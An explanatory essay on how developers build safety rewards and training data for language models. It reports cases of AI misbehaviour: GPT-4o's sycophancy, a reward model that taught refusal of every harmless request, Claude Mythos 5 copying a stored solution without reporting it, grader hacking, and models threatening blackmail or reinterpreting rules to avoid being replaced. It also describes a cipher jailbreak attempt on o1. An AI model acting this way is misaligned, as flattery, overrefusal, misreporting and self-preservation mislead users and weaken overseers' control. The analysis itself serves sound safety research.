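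With the best instructions that Lee's team found, the AI judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The figure for summaries is about as high as agreement between people, which earlier research had put at 73–77% for that dataset. Agreement on summaries fell to 63% when a smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, was the judge.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the tasks were short texts that an evaluator could read in full. The experiment doesn't show whether AI and human judges would be interchangeable for long agentic tasks or for answers that only a specialist can check. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as the book, still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match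 human feedback. In the review, the central questions about AI feedback are how closely an AI judge's preferences follow people's and how any bias in its preferences affects the trained model.

More recent work has compared the labels directly, without training a chat model on each kind. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two agreement rates for each way of labelling. AI judges working alone reached 75% and 63%, and people working without AI tools reached 81% and 76%. AI labelling with human curation reached 87% and 77%, and adding retrieved samples raised these rates to 93% and 84%. If these figures hold more generally, a developer has good reason to combine people and models, and it will often be more useful to ask which decisions in a current pipeline the developer left to people than whether people or AI did the labelling.

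### Whether AI feedback is human feedback at one remove

One can reasonably argue that the distinction between human and AI judges hardly matters, because people write the principles that an AI judge applies. In *Constitutional AI*, people wrote every principle and the worked examples that showed the judging model what to do. Bai and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF isn't direct human oversight either, since its reward comes from a model.

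The objection depends on how far the principles determine the judge's choice. One of Anthropic's principles was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Two sensible judges could apply that principle to the same pair of responses and disagree. Principles also conflict, and the 2022 method didn't rank them. It drew one at random for each comparison.

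*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how judges use this freedom. The researchers took 21 principles that an earlier project had gathered from the public. They asked GPT-4o which answer each principle favoured in pairs from two public datasets, including Anthropic's human comparisons on harmlessness. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. The researchers used these conflicts to work out which principles each judge tends to put first, then compared the judges' rankings.

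The researchers measured the share of pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite order. This share is 0% for identical rankings and would average 50% for unrelated ones. Compared with the human raters in Anthropic's data, GPT-4o scored 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-V3 53%. Two reward models that the researchers had trained on the human choices scored 14% and 21%, so they matched the raters' priorities much more closely than the general-purpose models did. On the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap was smaller, with the three general-purpose models scoring between 16% and 25% and the trained reward models about 16%.

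The study doesn't show that the human choices were better. Where the principles didn't conflict and favoured one answer, the human raters in Anthropic's data still chose the other answer 29% of the time. Part of this disagreement is probably an artefact, since the raters had never seen these principles and GPT-4o decided what they implied. But the disagreement casts some doubt on the clearest results in favour of AI feedback. Lee and colleagues used the same Anthropic dataset for harmless dialogue, and the human-feedback models in *Constitutional AI* learned from data that Anthropic collected in the same period. AI feedback may have done better partly because those human labels were poor.

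The objection is right about where the standards come from, but the two kinds of feedback still differ, because people can write a principle without having any say in how it applies to a particular answer. Readers should therefore record separately who wrote the standard and who applied it. Bai and colleagues also saw a practical risk in having AI models apply it, because developers who need less human feedback can more easily release models whose behaviour few people have observed.

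### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The term "human feedback" can cover different groups of people, and the difference between them is equally important. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

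OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains that the company's post-training combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it examines added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, so the user ratings are a likely cause but not the only one.

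Users also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small user trial and most of the automated tests had gone well. OpenAI released the model and later called that decision wrong. Because user approval was part of both the reward and the test, the trial was unlikely to reveal whether the model had become too good at winning approval.

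OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a normal part of teaching models to apply the Model Spec, but the May account describes a reward signal based on these clicks as new in the update. The two accounts would be consistent if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently, for example to choose training examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

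OpenAI could have truthfully described this update as trained with "human feedback", but most readers would have pictured paid raters following a policy that discourages sycophancy. The users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down had no such instructions and no reason to mark down an answer that made them feel good.

Han and colleagues at Meta ran into the same problem. They distinguish "user feedback" from the "human feedback" of trained raters, and they built a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to an answer with a heart. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The trained model also learned to end answers with lines that attracted hearts, such as "Bye! Sending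 Love!"

The effect on refusals matters most for safety. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data helped only slightly. Han and colleagues left the bias in place and relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They found that people often click a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on the clicks learns to favour flattery. People also tend not to click a thumbs-up when the model asks a useful clarifying question, but to click one for the final answer, which teaches the model to favour long answers over questions.

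Meta took its main reward from comparisons by trained raters, but also used predictions of user behaviour to help select answers for further training. A company that does this could truthfully write that it doesn't use thumbs ratings as a reward in RL, even though those ratings influence which answers the model learns to imitate.

### Passages about crowd workers

Anthropic's recent cards no longer specify a kind of feedback, so the best remaining evidence of human judgement is the passage on crowd workers in cards such as the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lists the workers' tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which suggests but does not establish that people's choices taught the model what is safe.

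The 2022 paper shows why that doesn't follow. Crowd workers did all three jobs in that project:

- **Preference selection:** they chose the more helpful of two answers, which gave the 135,296 human comparisons.
- **Safety evaluation:** they compared models for harmlessness, 8,135 times in the main tests.
- **Adversarial testing:** they wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers, and the researchers reused these in training.

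Anthropic's passage would have accurately described that project, even though an AI model produced all the harmlessness comparisons used to train its preference model.

The passage doesn't establish that the workers' choices contribute to a safety reward. Anthropic doesn't say what the workers compare answers for, which could be helpfulness, writing style or safety. It also doesn't say how it uses their choices, which could train a reward model, check an AI judge or compare two finished models before release. The passage has its own section in the card, separate from the one on training data and process, so its placement doesn't settle the matter either.

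In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic also names human feedback as a training technique and lists users who had opted in as a source of data. But the card still doesn't show whether people judged helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, or whether the users' data included any ratings.

For Fable 5, an accurate note would be, "People select preferred answers and test the model for safety. Anthropic does not state who or what judged safety during training." The second sentence is needed because the passage doesn't show that people had no role in judging safety during training either. Anthropic may well use human comparisons about safety, alone or alongside AI ones. A reader could confirm this only with a statement that links the workers' safety judgements to the reward, such as a count of human harmlessness comparisons used to train a reward model.

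## What produced the reward: learned models, rules, rubrics or automatic checks

We can know who judged a model's answers without knowing how those judgements became the scores used in reinforcement learning. Four kinds of grader can produce these scores, and many developers combine several.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | How it turns an answer into a number | What the developer supplies |
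|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A network fitted to comparisons gives the whole answer one score | Many comparisons, from people or AI models |
| Written rule checked by a classifier | A classifier detects a feature, such as an apology, and a formula converts the finding into points | The rule, the classifier and the formula |
| Prompted model with a rubric | A language model reads the answer and a list of criteria, then gives a grade | The rubric and a capable model |
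| Check against a known result | A program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs tests on the model's code | Problems with known answers or tests |

Rules and rubrics overlap because the classifier that checks a rule is often a prompted language model, like the grader that applies a rubric. The practical difference is that the developer sets a fixed formula for combining the results of rule checks, while a rubric's grader usually weighs the criteria itself.

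A learned reward model can pick up a pattern that nobody meant to put in the comparisons. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI. The researchers trained a reward model partly on human ratings of answers to safety-related prompts, then trained a chat model against it. The chat model got a perfect score for safety but refused every harmless request in the test set. In the safety data, only a third of the harmless prompts came with a badly rated refusal, so well-rated refusals outnumbered badly rated ones by three to one. As a result, the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer, even though the safety examples were only 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed the data by hand, adding refusals as bad answers to harmless prompts.

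A rule-based reward depends only on what the rule checks. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) concerns unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing particular knowledge. Its simplest reward is 1 if an answer contains no text pattern from a forbidden list, and 0 otherwise. A refusal, a paraphrase that avoids the listed patterns and an irrelevant remark would all score 1.

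Rule-based rewards also reflect the errors of the language models that grade answers against the rules. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on yes-or-no questions about answers. The largest was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Chat models trained with the smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

A model prompted with a rubric can assess qualities that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether a refusal is respectful. But this grader has to interpret the rubric, and the model being trained can learn which kinds of presentation the grader rewards.

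Good presentation is less likely to affect a check against a known result, but the check covers only the result. Anthropic describes a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 was working on code whose stored history contained the finished solution. The model used that solution and didn't mention it in its final report. Nothing in the task forbade this, and a test that only runs the code can't distinguish a copied solution from an original one. These checks also suit mathematics and programming better than refusals, which rarely have a single correct form.

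### Google's RL*F

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on that family of models, names two graders in its section on safety training. Google combines their scores into the reward and calls the method "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL*F.

The first is the Data Reward Model, which learns to predict people's preferences from their feedback, as in RLHF in the narrow sense. Google gathers prompts from conversations between people and models, or between two models, and generates a range of responses. People then give feedback, often by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

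The other grader is the Critic, a prompted model that grades responses against rubrics. It needs no new preference data, and Google can revise a rubric offline without more human feedback.

A reader who saw only the label "RLHF", which Google gave the Transparency Index, would not know about the Critic or that its written rubrics directly affect the model. That reader might ask who the raters were and what instructions they had, which would help in understanding the Data Reward Model. To understand the Critic, the reader would need to ask what the rubrics contain, who wrote them and which model applies them.

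Readers could also misjudge what caused a change in behaviour. Gemini 2.0 models refused many harmless requests. On Google's measure of helpfulness and instruction following, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13.2% below Gemini 1.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% above it. Google says it worked on reducing refusals for the 2.5 models. It could have done so with new human comparisons, a revised rubric, a different balance between the two graders, or new examples for supervised fine-tuning. New human comparisons would be the obvious explanation under ordinary RLHF, but under RL*F Google could have changed the reward without consulting any raters.

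Google doesn't give the weight of each grader or the text of the rubrics. The rubrics probably reflect the safety policies and the two aims Google states just before the passage, helping the user and assuming good intent. But Google says only that it builds its metrics from those policies and aims.

In the report's general section on post-training, Google also mentions "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Verifiable rewards are checks against a known result, so Gemini 2.5 learned from at least three of the four kinds of grader. The section on automated red teaming, where models try to provoke bad behaviour from Gemini, mentions a reward signal too. That signal improves the attackers' prompts, so it isn't evidence of how Google graded Gemini's answers.

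### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI was already mixing rewards in 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models" that provide an additional reward during "RLHF fine-tuning". Despite the name, each one is GPT-4 itself, prompted to classify an answer according to a human-written rubric. An example rubric has four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, and a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

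Because of these graders, even GPT-4's "RLHF" included a reward that didn't come from human comparisons. OpenAI added them because models trained with RLHF alone sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocuous requests. An early version of GPT-4, for example, would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributed these problems partly to incomplete instructions for its human labellers.

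Mu and colleagues later published a version of the method in detail:

1. The researchers wrote 21 propositions, which are short statements that are true or false of an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user's morals.
2. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a given answer. The researchers tuned its prompts on 518 answers that they had labelled by hand.
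3. Rules defined the best combination of propositions for each type of request. A request for criminal advice called for a brief apology and a refusal, a message about self-harm called for a more sympathetic refusal, and a harmless request called for an answer.
4. The researchers had a model generate good and bad answers to about 6,700 prompts. They used these to fit a weight for each proposition, so that better answers under the rules received higher totals.
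5. During reinforcement learning, they added the weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model.

The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for either one proposition or an overall class such as "ideal", and $w_i$ is its weight. Human judgements therefore shaped helpfulness, while written rules shaped safety. *Constitutional AI* divided the two similarly, but Mu and colleagues used the grader's probabilities directly in the reward instead of training a preference model on them.

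The researchers compared the result with two baselines. One used only helpfulness data, and the other added safety ratings from experienced annotators, after the repair that stopped the model from refusing everything. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data and reward | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
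|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that drops sharply if either percentage is low. The rule-based reward scored clearly higher than human safety ratings, but its lead over helpfulness data alone was small relative to the margins of error.

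The ranking also depends on treating unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally bad. In an automated check on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rule-based reward and 69.3% for the one trained on helpfulness data alone. A developer that considers one dangerous answer much worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human ratings.

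OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, published in July 2024, confirms that OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. OpenAI describes them as plugging into "the standard RLHF pipeline", so "RLHF" in an OpenAI document from that period may include a rule-based component. The 2024 plan is only weak evidence that OpenAI used these rewards for a 2026 model.

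### How the weight changes the winner

When a developer adds two scores, the result depends on the weight given to each. Suppose answer A has a preference score of 2.0 but breaks a safety rule, so its rule score is 0. Answer B has a preference score of 1.2 and follows the rule, so its rule score is 1.

| Weight of the rule | Total for A | Total for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | A |
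| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |

Training pushes the model towards breaking the rule when the weight is 0.5 and towards following it when the weight is 1.0. The developer could describe both models as "trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences and safety rules", but that description leaves out the weight, which decides the behaviour.

The weight also shows how strong a human preference the rule can override. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.8 means judges would choose A about 69% of the time. A rule with a weight of 1.0 overrides that preference, but not one with a gap above 1.0. A published weight is useful only if readers know the scale of the scores. If the developer doubled all the preference scores, the rule would need a weight above 1.6 to override the same preference.

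Mu and colleagues chose their weights by asking for a clear margin. For each pair of answers, their fitting procedure minimised this loss:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\right)$$

The loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. If B is the better answer in the example, the loss is 1.8 minus the weight, so this pair alone would push the weight up to 1.8. With thousands of pairs and about 20 weights for each type of request, the fitted weights are a compromise among the pairs.

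The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by ten. In tests on a medium-sized model, the larger weights cut unsafe answers from 3.8% to 1.4%, but raised needless refusals from 9.7% to 12.3%. The share of harmful requests that the model refused in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. The propositions and the method were the same in both runs. (The paper's table of raw results appears to have the headings for safety and over-refusal swapped, so these figures follow its text.)

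OpenAI made the same point in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, writing that the reward signals "and their relative weighting" shape the final behaviour. A list of graders would have included the new signal from user ratings, but it would not have shown that the primary signal had lost influence.

Publishing a complete formula can take one line. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* gives one of its rewards as:

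$$R = 0.4F + 0.6NF$$

$F$ is 1 if the answer contains no forbidden pattern and 0 if it contains one, which makes the whole reward zero. $N$ is a classifier's confidence that the answer is not a refusal. If there is no forbidden pattern, a certain refusal ($N = 0$) scores 0.4 and a certain non-refusal ($N = 1$) scores 1.0. Another reward in the same study uses the same classifier to encourage refusals, so "We trained with a refusal classifier" would be true of both rewards.

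A company could say which grader takes priority when helpfulness conflicts with a safety rule, even if it doesn't publish the weight given to each grader. It could fairly object that outsiders would learn little from a list of weights when there are dozens of graders and the weights may change during training.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI handled that conflict differently for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in training a model to either comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. The new method builds on deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written policies, but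 changes the reward to focus on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request.

One reward model scores safety, $s$, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer gets a safety score of 0 for a serious violation of the policy, 1 for full compliance, and something in between for a minor violation. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

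The following scores, invented for illustration, show how this differs from adding. The last column is a sum in which helpfulness counts double.

| Answer to a risky request | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | $2h + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Many details, with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
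| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the safe overview first, while adding them ranks the answer with the minor violation first. Doubling every helpfulness score would double every product and leave their order unchanged, so a weight like the one in the earlier example would not affect the ranking. The ranking now depends on how severely the safety model marks a minor violation. If it gave the second answer 0.7 instead of 0.5, the product would be 0.63 and that answer would win. A disclosure that gave the formula but didn't explain the severity scale would still omit important information.

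OpenAI's two published rewards can also score the same answer differently, though "reinforcement learning for safety" would describe training with either. Under Mu and colleagues' rules for criminal advice, an ideal refusal had to contain only a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. The safe-completion reward favours a refusal that also offers alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the version trained with the new method, compared with 87% from the version trained on refusals. The reviewers also found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The method also changed the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. Yuan and colleagues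 give the reward's formula and define what each reward model scores, but they don't say whose judgements those models learned from, so a reader can't tell from the paper whose judgements shaped GPT-5's reward.

### Models that reason about their graders

At least some coding tasks for a version of Claude Mythos 5 used model-based graders to reward behaviour. This detail is missing from the card's paragraph on training but appears in its section on "grader awareness". Models sometimes form expectations about how they will be graded, and these can affect what they learn. Anthropic studied this in a version that differs from the final model, comparing coding environments (training tasks together with their scoring) that had a high or low risk of "grader hacking". The researchers define grader hacking as exploiting model-based graders for a higher reward.

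The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Because the tool can produce false descriptions, they also measured how closely the activity resembled the model's activity on sentences about being graded. The two methods broadly agreed.

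Most of the model's awareness of the grader was passive, meaning it only represented that a grader existed. In some cases, almost always in the high-risk environments, it seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader. Both kinds of awareness became more common in those environments during training, and the model rarely mentioned either in its text.

The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with grader awareness. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, point out its own good conduct or say that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests that these habits had been increasing that reward.

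Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial and not concerning for the model's alignment. It found little grader awareness in transcripts from internal use of the model, and no dramatic increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed that awareness. Grader awareness probably explains only part of the habits, because when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common but awareness fell only modestly.

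Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report a similar result for OpenAI's models in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They found that "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the increase in o3 came before any safety training, so safety graders can't have caused it.

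*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* raises the objection that any capable model will make inferences about where its input came from. That is a good reason not to treat awareness alone as alarming. It matters more whether a model changes its behaviour to suit what it believes the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose testing this by training contrasting beliefs into a model and comparing the results.

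A model that thinks about its grader can raise its score in different ways, depending on the type of grader. If the grader is a language model that reads the whole answer, advertising good conduct can help. It doesn't affect the score from a program that only runs tests, where the model would gain more by guessing what the tests cover and neglecting everything else. With a reward model fitted to human choices, it might gain by flattering the user, and with a written rule, by including the required phrase.

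This matters for safety training because a prompted grader that rewards caution could teach a model to sound cautious without being more careful. Anthropic's study covered coding tasks, so it doesn't show that this happened with refusals. A reader who wanted to investigate this for Mythos 5 would first need to know what graded the model's answers to harmful requests, but the card's paragraph on training doesn't mention a grader.

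## What the model was trained on: comparisons, demonstrations or written policies

Graders can influence behaviour only in situations that come up during training. The training data determines those situations and how the developer presents the desired behaviour. Safety data can consist of ranked answers, example answers, reasoning about a written policy, or documents about how an AI system should behave.

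### One request in four formats

*STAR-1* (2025), a paper on a public safety dataset, gives the example request "How to write a deceptive email to steal banking details?" The table shows a training record for that request in each format. Everything except the request is invented for illustration.

| Format | Contents of the record | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | The request, a preferred answer (a refusal that offers help with spotting such emails) and a rejected answer (a draft of the email) | The first answer is better than the second |
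| Demonstration | The request and the refusal | To write answers like this one |
| Written policy with reasoning | The request, reasoning that recalls a rule against helping to steal personal data and applies it, and the refusal | To consult the rule before answering |
| Document about intended character | A magazine article about an AI assistant that turned down such a request because it cared about the people who would lose money | What this assistant is like |

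A developer can turn a preference pair into a demonstration by deleting the rejected answer. *Beyond SFT* (2025), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, mentions a dataset of safe and unsafe reasoning that researchers have used both as preference pairs and for supervised fine-tuning. A reader therefore can't tell from the words "preference data" in a card how the developer trained on that data.

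A developer can also use the pairs without a reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, with this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y_-$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an unchanged copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the model has become to write one of the two answers. The logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, replace the reward model's scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

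The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and divides the probability of the rejected answer by 100. The difference is then about 3.9, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52.

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits in 2026, ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely. A bounded version of DPO sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team concluded it wasn't worth using.

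The team had a model write the preferred answer in each of those pairs with a description of the trait in its instructions, and the rejected answer without it. The labels came from how the answers were produced, and no judge chose between them. A developer could still truthfully call such pairs "preference data" in a card.

Demonstrations have a different weakness. A model can learn a pattern from them that looks harmless in any single example. The same team wrote examples in which the model reasonably asked for clarification of vague requests, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

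### Two meanings of "policy"

In a system card, "policy" usually means a written text about how a model should behave, but in reinforcement learning research it means the model being trained. For example, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that "directly distills the target reward model into the policy", which means training the chat model to reflect the reward model's scores.

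In the GPT-6 Astra card, "model policies" must mean written rules rather than policies in the reinforcement learning sense, because OpenAI says that it has set these policies and that its models follow them.

The card also mentions a "confirmation policy" for when Astra should stop and ask for approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI trains Astra to follow this policy and includes it in the deployed agent's instructions. In tests on simulated office work, Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases without the policy in its instructions and 3.0% with it. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including the policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. It made much less difference for Astra because Astra's rate was already low without it.

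On-policy data consists of answers generated by the current version of the model being trained. "Policy" here has its reinforcement learning sense and doesn't refer to written rules. Reinforcement learning normally uses on-policy data, as in the third step of the InstructGPT pipeline. Answers written by contractors or generated by a different model are off-policy. Methods that train on a fixed collection of answers, as DPO usually does, are called offline.

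The difference affects which mistakes training can correct. When a model writes its own answers, the grader can mark down the mistakes that model makes. A fixed collection may omit those mistakes and include others the model would never make. But on-policy answers are limited by what the model already tends to write, which can be a disadvantage when it can't yet handle a situation well.

### Deliberative alignment

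OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method teaches the model the text of OpenAI's safety specifications, which are written policies for different categories of request. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it places the relevant specification in the system prompt. The model writes out reasoning that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the specification filters these examples.
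3. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts without seeing the specification. The reward model, which does have access to it, scores the responses.

Because step 3 deletes the specification from the prompt, the model can reproduce the reasoning only by learning what the specification contains. If the specification stayed there, the model would learn to apply a text it can see.

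In RLHF and Constitutional AI, only the judge uses the written policy, and the chat model learns from the judge's choices. A developer could therefore say it "used its safety policy in training" whether or not it trained the model on the policy's content.

In one published example, a user asks o1 how their pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The user encodes the question with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the question, identifies the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and decides to refuse.

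OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of them matched o1's combination of resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI also reports that the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of prompt and needed no answers written or labelled by people. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the method.

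BlueDot's explainer *Deliberative alignment* compares the method's RL step to RLHF with an AI instead of human labellers. A developer that uses "RLHF" in the broad sense could therefore apply the term to deliberative alignment, and readers could not tell that the model had learned the text of a policy.

Yuan and colleagues confirm that OpenAI used the method for o1 and o3. In the version they developed for GPT-5, the reward models score only the prompt and the final answer. This avoids rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks compliant, although the fine-tuning stage still trains on the reasoning.

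A model that has learned a policy must still recognize when it applies. When o3 received the suspiciously worded request about igniting a pyrotechnic material, it discussed the policy in its reasoning and refused. In the published extract of its reasoning about the neutrally worded version, it treated the request as a technical calculation and didn't mention the policy.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the method works well for enforcing a content policy but objects to relying on it as the main way to align a model. If a model doesn't share the purpose of the rules, more time to think about them could help it do the wrong thing.

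*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. The researchers tested open-weight Qwen models in a scenario where an AI agent handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. After training on a specification that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers added explanations of the values behind the rules, and to 12% when they added more detailed rules instead.

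### What the Astra card supports

Deliberative alignment would explain why reasoning helps Astra follow "specific guidelines and model policies", as OpenAI puts it in the card. Astra's training probably includes some version of the method, given OpenAI's record with o1, o3 and GPT-5.

However, the sentence would also be true if OpenAI put the policies in the model's instructions, as it does with the confirmation policy, or showed them only to the graders.

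Astra learned the Model Spec through varied examples, but these could include reasoning about the text or be ordinary demonstrations, so they don't settle the matter either. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports experiments in which training on varied cases made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. It concludes that cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules.

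A mention of the Model Spec may also refer to testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a target that the company can train models towards and evaluate them against, and says that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well models follow the Spec.

An accurate note on Astra would be, "OpenAI used examples to teach the model to apply the Model Spec. It used deliberative alignment for earlier reasoning models but does not name the method here."

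### Character training

Anthropic's entries for several Claude models mention training of character traits. The best public description suggests that this training uses preference data from an AI judge rather than a separate kind of data. RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* quotes an interview with Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who calls character training a variant of Constitutional AI. The researchers write descriptions of traits, and the model then generates questions related to each trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

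Askell describes the process as "without any human data", but people still took part. Anthropic said that for Claude 3, the first models trained this way, researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

The RLHF Book defines character training as shaping the manner of a model's responses rather than their content. That distinction is hard to apply to traits such as honesty or respect for human oversight, which affect what the model does as well as how it sounds. The term also doesn't specify a training method. Anthropic, for example, has used documents to teach Claude about its intended character.

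### The gap in Claude 4's safety data

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of a change in its safety data. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, behaviour it calls "agentic misalignment". In the best-known test, models working as an email agent learned that an engineer planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him.

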